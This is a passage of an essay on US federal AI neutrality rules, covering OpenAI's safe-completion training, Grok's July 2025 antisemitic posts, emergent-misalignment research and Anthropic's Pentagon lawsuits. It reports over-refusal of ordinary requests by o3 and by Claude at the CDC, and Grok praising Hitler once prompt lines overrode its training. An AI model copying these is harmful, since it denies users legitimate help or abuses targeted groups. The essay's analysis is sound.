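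Both changes came before the order, so they can't be responses to it, but they could be responses to the politics behind it. Trump had been back in office for three weeks when OpenAI published its revision, and Republicans had complained about "woke" chatbots since at least the Gemini episode a year before. OpenAI attributed the revision to user feedback and continued research. Outsiders can't tell which of these motives led to the changes, and the companies may have had all of them.

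### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI next changed how its models refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), released on 7 August 2025, the same day as GPT-5, describes a fault in the older method, which trained a model to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. The researchers gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one, though a bad actor could have used the details however the request was worded.

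The new method scores the answer instead of the request. One reward model rates how well an answer complies with OpenAI's safety rules (s), and another rates how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks for jokes about how stupid an ethnic group is. To use invented scores, a bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so with s at 1 and h at 0.1 it earns 0.1. Telling the jokes earns nothing, however funny they are, because s is 0. Declining in a sentence and offering jokes about disastrous family dinners might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, earning 0.6. The older method would have counted both ways of declining as correct refusals, but this one gives the more helpful answer six times the reward.

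The formula can also encourage mild violations. A joke that only slightly breaks the rules might score 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.45. That is less than the reward for offering the dinner jokes but much more than the reward for a bare refusal, so training pushes the model towards a mild violation when it can't find a good alternative. Developers can limit this by scoring mild violations more harshly, but that also brings back some of the old caution.

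Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. More than half involved illegal activity, and others covered hate speech, sexual content and private data. They generated four answers to each prompt and had a reasoning model grade them. Their cleanest comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. When its answers were safe, the model trained on safe completions was more helpful in every category. On prompts with malicious intent, its average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Safety held steady or improved in most categories, with some of the larger gains on malicious hate-speech prompts. The exception was a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity, where the additional failures were probably less serious, which is roughly what one would expect from the formula.

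The comparison between released models looks even better, with GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. But it is harder to interpret because the two models also differed in design, training data and general ability, any of which could have contributed.

Human reviewers agreed with the automated graders. The reviewers saw pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model wrote which or seeing OpenAI's rules. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. All of these prompts concerned illegal activity, so the human results don't confirm the finding on hate speech.

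This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more useful on sensitive requests without making it more harmful. It is less direct evidence about over-refusal, since Yuan and colleagues mostly report how helpful the safe answers were, not how often the model refused requests it should have answered. They come closest to measuring over-refusal with a set of 620 biology prompts that included harmless questions chosen because they looked dangerous. The new training raised helpfulness on that set by about half a point and left safety unchanged. Anthropic's 2026 election tests support the same conclusion, since its models declined harmful requests and answered legitimate ones almost without error.

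The paper came out 15 days after the order, but the order is very unlikely to have prompted the method, which OpenAI had already used to train GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues give technical reasons for the change and don't mention neutrality.

It might even cause trouble under the mandate. Their grading scale gives a little credit to an answer that doesn't help with the task but offers safety education or general guidance on well-being. GSA may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and an official might find some in a paragraph on why ethnic jokes are hurtful, but would find none in "I can't help with that". The dinner jokes would be safer, both for avoiding harm and for complying with the mandate.

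### Grok in July 2025

The best-documented case of a model producing hate speech after its developer loosened its restraints is Grok, which xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok's instructions had caused problems before that. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that in February 2025 users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts and review changes before they took effect. The same month, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews.

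Musk also wanted to change the training data. In June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is harmless and that Michelle Obama is a man.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

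On 8 July a troll account with a Jewish-sounding surname posted that children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas were "future fascists". In its replies, Grok suggested that people with such surnames keep turning up in "anti-white" activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. When a user asked why, it wrote approvingly of rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler". By that evening, xAI was deleting posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it on X. The next day, Musk attributed Grok's behaviour to its being "too compliant to user prompts".

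Many accounts attribute all this to the line about political incorrectness, but xAI did not. In an apology several days later, it blamed old code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The code had been live for 16 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the technical part of the statement. xAI had removed instructions and run experiments to see which ones caused the behaviour, and it identified three:

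- one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one telling it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response;
- one telling it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

Only the line about giving offence relates to politics, and none of the lines mentions Jews, Hitler or hate speech. According to xAI, they led Grok to prioritise matching the thread over answering responsibly or refusing. If the thread was hateful, Grok's replies were too. The company didn't change Grok's weights, so whatever training the model had in declining such requests was presumably still there, but a few sentences were enough to override it.

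This explanation comes from the company with the most to lose, and xAI did not publish the experiments. It is plausible because it accounts for Grok's replies being worst where users were provoking it. It doesn't account for Grok's replies casting doubt on the Holocaust in May, two months before the update. xAI evidently didn't regard political incorrectness as the problem in itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI still instructed Grok in the corrected prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them with empirical evidence and not just anecdotes.

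That condition is sensible, and it shows how a developer can invite unpopular claims without inviting abuse. But the episode is a warning for the vendor with the border speeches. The instruction "Write political speeches for any side" is harmless by itself but might be harmful when combined with other lines about being bold or matching the user's tone.

### The purchase and the petitions

The Grok incident came two weeks before Trump's order, so the order did not cause it. That timing does not settle whether the order should have kept Grok out of government.

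On 28 August 2025, more than 30 groups asked OMB to block Grok from federal use. Most opposed many of Trump's policies (Axios, 2025), but they based their case on his order. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* argues that Grok's ideological bias, erratic behaviour and tolerance for hate speech made it incompatible with the administration's own principles. The following month, GSA signed the 42-cent agreement offering Grok to every agency until March 2027, the longest deal of its kind so far.

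The coalition wrote again in October. By then it could draw on testimony from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had answered senators' questions about Grok on 10 September. When Senator Jacky Rosen read him examples of antisemitic output, he replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" and were the kind of behaviour the order was meant to help avoid. Senator Ed Markey showed him a post in which Grok described itself as trained to be conservative. Kratsios said that a model would violate the order if it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate.

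Public Citizen's *OMB Urged (Again) to Suspend Federal Use of Grok AI* overstates these answers by treating them as an official acknowledgment that Grok violated the order. Kratsios agreed that the examples were untruthful, but he never said that the product GSA had bought violated the order. By the time of the deal, xAI had replaced the version that produced the July posts with Grok 4.

The coalition's argument is still strong on truth-seeking. Casting doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust is a false answer about history, and the truth-seeking principle, unlike the neutrality one, doesn't depend on what the developer intended. xAI has better defences on neutrality. It surely did not intend Grok to praise Hitler, and because it publishes its system prompts, it could claim the exception for judgments that users can readily see. The instruction to presume that the media are biased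 is a deliberate and somewhat political judgment, but users could see it. Timing was also a problem, because GSA made the agreement three months before OMB issued M-26-04, which is less strict about existing contracts.

In early 2026, Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* asked OMB to state publicly whether anyone had ever evaluated Grok under the neutrality order. Grok had produced sexualised images of women and apparent minors without consent, by one count about one a minute on 28 December. The images show a gap in the order, which does not require a model to refuse anything. They are neither false answers to factual questions nor partisan judgments, so it is hard to see which of the order's two principles they break. The coalition had a stronger basis for its request in M-25-21, the memorandum on high-impact AI.

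Agencies have shown little interest in Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* counted more than 400 government uses of AI that named a vendor in the 2025 inventories. Three involved xAI or Grok, and 234 involved OpenAI's technology. However, in early 2026 the federal personnel office added Grok to its list of tools in production and labelled it "Low-impact", according to FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure*.

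### Reducing political refusals without allowing hate speech

The vendor with the border speeches wants to change one kind of refusal without changing a related kind. OpenAI's method makes this easier in principle, since every safety-related prompt belongs to a category with its own rules. A developer could rewrite the rules for political persuasion and keep those for hate unchanged. The results on hate-speech prompts are also encouraging, because helpfulness rose without a loss of safety. Related behaviours don't always change together, as with the toxicity and identity-bias scores that Dunivin and colleagues mention.

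But all the categories share one set of weights, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can have broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws and no political or hateful content. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class.

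The control experiment is the most relevant result for a vendor under neutrality pressure. It suggests that a model learns something about the kind of assistant it is supposed to be, as well as the task itself. Training on border speeches that a politician has openly requested might therefore do no damage, while training a model to make offensive remarks that nobody asked for could plausibly affect its behaviour much more widely. This extrapolates from code to politics and would need testing.

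Whatever the training method, someone also has to judge where political argument ends and abuse begins. A speech for tighter border controls is easy to distinguish from a paragraph of abuse about immigrants, but a speech that calls immigrants an invasion is not easy to classify. Raters told to stop marking down political speeches will have to decide whether that speech counts as political argument or abuse, and the reward model will apply their decision to thousands of similar cases.

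The vendor can at least check for damage by measuring refusals of both the border speeches and plainly abusive requests before and after the change. Suppose refusals of the border speeches fall from 10% to 1%, as intended, but refusals of abusive requests also fall, from 98% to 90%. The model now complies with 10% of abusive requests, five times the earlier 2%. If a developer publishes only the political figure, as Meta did, readers cannot tell whether this has happened.

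On present evidence, a developer can probably reduce refusals on political topics while keeping those for hate speech, if it trains for and measures both. The risk is greater if it adds a vague instruction to be less politically correct and leaves the limits unstated.

### Whether the mandate makes models less safe for everyone

Opponents of the mandate predict that it will weaken safety well beyond government use. Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion*, an opinion article by a philosopher, argues that the order made basic protections politically risky by labelling them "woke", though it didn't change what companies may do with their products. If a vendor relaxes a model's safety behaviour to please a contracting officer, and all its customers share the same weights, the change also affects a teenager using the public chatbot.

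Government and other customers largely use the same models. Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, its ordinary product for large organisations. Government versions can differ in their prompts and filters. Daily Kos' *Elon Musk's awful AI scores another win, courtesy of Donald Trump*, a partisan article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says a GSA official assured the White House that Grok's government platform was separate from the public one. However, a separate platform doesn't necessarily have its own weights.

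Vendors won't necessarily retrain their models to be less cautious. They can meet most complaints by changing the prompt or filter settings for one customer, and even GSA's strictest draft did not require retraining. Some may prefer to give up the business. Companies told GSA in the summer that they might have to sell to the government by other routes, Will reported. A contract worth 42 cents per agency gives vendors little reason to retrain a model with hundreds of millions of users, although they accept such prices because they hope for much larger contracts later.

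Supporters of the mandate would predict that it only corrects excess caution. The changes at Meta and OpenAI show that there was some to correct, and that developers considered part of it a defect in their own products. The problem seems to persist. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), published in July by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Some of that difference may come from the text those governments allow online rather than from safety training. Still, it is hard to argue that these models have become too free in their political speech.

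The mandate has no means of making this more hopeful prediction come true. The order penalises vendors for bias but not for overcorrecting by dropping useful safeguards. Some contracts partly fill this gap. GSA, for example, requires notice of weakened guardrails within seven days. But the notice only informs the agency of what happened, and the public may never see it.

None of the changes at Meta, OpenAI or xAI shows a developer dropping a safeguard because of the order. Three of them came before the order, and OpenAI's safe completions were ready when Trump signed it. Homeland Security Newswire's article names no such case either. The closest example in the article is Anthropic, which it says scrapped the binding principles in its main safety policy during its clash with the administration in early 2026. But that policy concerns catastrophic risks, the clash was over surveillance and autonomous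 weapons, and the article points only to the timing, without evidence that the clash caused the change.

An unannounced change to training would be difficult to detect from outside, so the lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring. Written rules are easier to check. OpenAI publishes versions of its Model Spec online, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still calls the document the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anyone can compare the rule on hateful content before and after July 2025, though unchanged wording wouldn't prove that the model still follows it.

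For now, the evidence on political questions fits the hopeful prediction better, while the evidence on hate speech is too thin to support either prediction. Changes to the model's training are probably riskier than changes to its filters. An agency's staff will see the results if a vendor relaxes their filter too far, and they can have the setting restored the same day. But if the vendor rewards the model for the wrong speeches, the mistake will reach every customer, and the vendor may not find it until the next round of training.

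## What the government may demand as a buyer

The government, as a buyer, can generally specify what a product must do. An agency that orders a chatbot for its benefits office may require it to answer in Spanish, quote the relevant regulation and avoid discussing elections. But if the agency cancels the contract because the vendor's chief executive criticised the president, it is punishing an opinion that has no bearing on how well the chatbot works. The First Amendment generally forbids this. The Supreme Court extended that protection to government contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a Kansas rubbish hauler who had criticised the county board.

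The neutrality mandate is harder to classify. It specifies a product, but partly by the opinions that developers may build into it.

### The constitutional argument for safety training

A vendor could argue that the government may not treat safety training as forbidden ideology:

1. A developer's choices about what its model will say are expression.
2. The government may not use a contract to control a company's expression outside that contract.
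3. A vendor with only one model cannot change it for the government alone.
4. A contract that makes the vendor remove safety training therefore controls what the vendor expresses to everyone, which the Constitution forbids.

No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a case about Trump's order, but the Supreme Court has decided relevant cases.

The best support for step 1 is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting the power of large social media platforms to remove or demote users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and ordering the posts in a feed such as Facebook's is expression, and that a state may not interfere with those choices to get a balance of views it prefers. Texas's law would have made platforms carry some posts supporting Nazi ideology, so her reasoning covers the kind of judgment behind a hate-speech rule.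 But the Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws applied to.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether anyone has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful content and leave the tool to determine what is hateful. Much of human-feedback fine-tuning resembles that, so a model developer's claim may not be stronger than Facebook's, even though a model composes text and a feed only sorts it. In the earlier joke example, the guideline against demeaning ethnic groups looks like an editorial policy, but nobody chose the resulting over-refusal of wedding jokes, so it is hard to say whose expression that refusal is.

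A vendor can't claim both that an uneven refusal was unintended, which is its best defence under the order, and that the same refusal deliberately expressed its values, which is its best defence under the First Amendment. It can, however, call a refusal expressive without conceding that it is ideological, because the First Amendment also protects non-ideological expression such as cookbooks and crossword puzzles.

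Lawyers disagreed about step 1 when Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 over limits on the use of its model Claude. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to drop those limits, though principled, "is not speech". It allows for an exception when the government requires a company to create bespoke expression, and suggests that language models might qualify because they are "in a sense built out of expression". *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably had such an argument. Both rely on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites that contradicted her beliefs. On that reasoning, a company told to train a new model to write ethnic jokes would have a stronger First Amendment claim than a company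 asked to sell a model it already had.

### Conditions inside and outside the contract

The main authority for step 2 is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV abroad on condition that each adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. This condition was of the second kind, because a group that has declared a belief to get a grant can't credibly take the opposite view in its other work.

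*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) favours the government. Federal rules barred family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion in a government-funded programme. The Court upheld the rules 5–4, partly because a clinic could still give that counselling in a separate programme with other money.

A clause requiring an agency's copy of a model to summarise extremist slogans resembles the rules in *Rust*, because it defines what the agency is paying for. A clause requiring the vendor to renounce diversity programmes, or to stop selling cautious models to anyone, resembles the HIV pledge. Trump's order is closer to *Rust*, because it covers only the models that agencies buy. But it also governs how developers trained those models, which happened before the sale and affects every copy.

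That makes step 3 important, but it is the weakest step. Vendors can change a system prompt or filter for one customer, and Anthropic even trains a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. The premise is more plausible for a vendor whose refusals come from its model's weights and who can't afford to train a second model. Even then, the government could point out that the clinics in *Rust* had to keep their abortion work physically and financially separate, and that the Court accepted that burden. A second model costs much more than a second reception desk, but a judge might still regard selling only one model as the vendor's own business decision.

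The argument therefore works against only some contract terms. GSA's abandoned ban on discretionary refusals would have been hard to challenge this way, because it did not require retraining. A vendor would have a much stronger case if officials had said they wanted to use federal contracts to change what chatbots tell the public.

### Whether the wording is too vague

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it more or less as they please. The order's undefined term "ideological judgment" looks vulnerable to that objection, but *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) makes it harder for a vendor to win on that ground. Congress had told the endowment, which gives federal grants to artists, to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs. The Court upheld this requirement 8–1. Justice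 Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that such wording might be too vague in a criminal law, but thought imprecision much less serious when the government is acting as a patron.

The government should have at least as much freedom when it buys as when it funds the arts, so a court is unlikely to strike down the whole order for vagueness. The vendor could reply that the artists in *Finley* risked only missing a grant, whereas a contractor terminated for bias may have to pay decommissioning costs. The difference is real, but ordinary contracts also contain loose terms such as "reasonable efforts", and judges routinely interpret them.

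In *Finley*, O'Connor left open a challenge to officials who use vague criteria to penalise views they dislike, and this is probably the more useful part of the case for a vendor. Suppose paired-prompt tests show that one company's model refuses conservative requests more often and another's refuses liberal requests more often, by the same amount, and the agency terminates only the first contract. The first company could challenge the termination rather than the wording of the criteria. The order's purpose section, which lists only ideas associated with the left, might help it prove that the agency was penalising a viewpoint.

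### The government's reply

The government can answer that it may buy what it wants and that vendors may decline to sell. An agency speaks to the public through the chatbot on its website, and no contractor has a right to put its own opinions there. The big developers also have plenty of other customers.

This reply is convincing for an ordinary purchase. Anthropic's own lawyer accepted the principle in court in May, arguing that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the reply assumes that a vendor who declines loses only the sale, an assumption tested by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the vendor also loses other customers because it declined, the government is doing more than choosing a product.

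### The Pentagon's strategy and Anthropic's two limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

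In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

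On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. LexBlog reported that the memorandum rejected both ideological "tuning" and usage limits beyond those in statute. Only the objection to tuning overlaps with the neutrality mandate, but officials soon attacked Anthropic's usage limits as ideology too.

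Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats are hard to reconcile, since he would be treating Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

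At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic received formal notices of the supply-chain designation on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close."

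Neither of the two limits seems left-wing. A ban on mass surveillance protects Republicans as much as Democrats, and the libertarian Cato Institute supported the company in court by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The "woke" label also does not match the test in Trump's own neutrality order, which concerns a model's outputs, not its vendor's usage policy.

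### The lawsuits and the rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under one of them straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March. The statutes define the risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
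| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious tampering, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious tampering, data extraction, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in early December | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

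The first ruling came on 26 March, when Lin, the judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under § 3252. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The administration then withdrew the § 3252 designation, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

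On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but did not yet decide whether the designation was lawful. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

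In August Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Most of the proof of motive came from the government's own documents. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the limits had existed for two years and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. She also found that Anthropic had not received a fair chance to respond and that its conduct did not meet the definition in § 3252.

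Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor. Courts give the government some leeway when it ends a contract or declines to award one. She held that this leeway did not apply here, because telling private companies to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic is an act of governing and has little to do with buying. At the hearing, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin thought earlier cases had already settled the question.

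A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly train limits into a future version, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

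The majority's reasoning matters for safety training generally. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks "manipulates" the product within the meaning of § 4713, even without a bad motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the statute turns on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). According to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the only outside brief that supported the government similarly argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

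MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, on the First Amendment, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

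The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the rulings are easier to reconcile than news headlines made it seem. They involve different statutes and different penalties. Excluding a product from the Pentagon's own supply chain is fairly close to a buyer's decision, whereas a government-wide ban and a boycott by private firms are not. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive, and Lin's account of it seems stronger. A buyer concerned only about a contract term would not need to call the seller's employees "Leftwing nut jobs", as Trump did, or complain about its press coverage.

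Henderson's objection also weakens the government's general reply that vendors are free to decline a sale. That freedom is limited if the Pentagon can respond to a refusal by barring the company's product from the work that every other contractor does for the department. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) similarly argued in a brief for Anthropic that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contracting.

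Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, given how many products contain restrictions that a supplier built in on purpose. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases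 since 2018. The request still appears to be pending in early December.

### Why the case does not settle hate-speech refusals

Neither court decided whether a safety limit is ideological. Lin treated the word "woke" as evidence of why the government acted, so she did not have to check whether it was accurate. She expressly left Anthropic's viewpoint discrimination claim undecided. The D.C. Circuit did not need to classify the limits either, because it considered the company's reasons irrelevant to the statute.

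In the dispute, Anthropic wanted to restrict what the Pentagon did with Claude, such as using it to watch Americans on a large scale. A refusal to write ethnic jokes is a different kind of restriction, because it limits how the model itself speaks about people. A model could have either restriction without the other, so a court that upheld a buyer's right to unrestricted use would not be deciding that declining to insult an ethnic group is partisan.

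The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could still affect more familiar refusals. Suppose a model's training makes it refuse to translate a terrorist group's threats for a military analyst because they contain slurs. On a literal reading, the developer has manipulated the product so that it fails at a lawful task, and a benign motive would be no defence. But the Secretary would also have to find that excluding the product was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Asking the vendor to fix the refusal would normally be less intrusive.

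That is roughly what happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, in the one episode in the record that resembles an ordinary refusal. Staff were using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the D.C. Circuit counted past refusals in the Pentagon's favour even though Anthropic had since resolved them. Lin found no evidence that the agency itself had thought the refusals malicious, or even careless.
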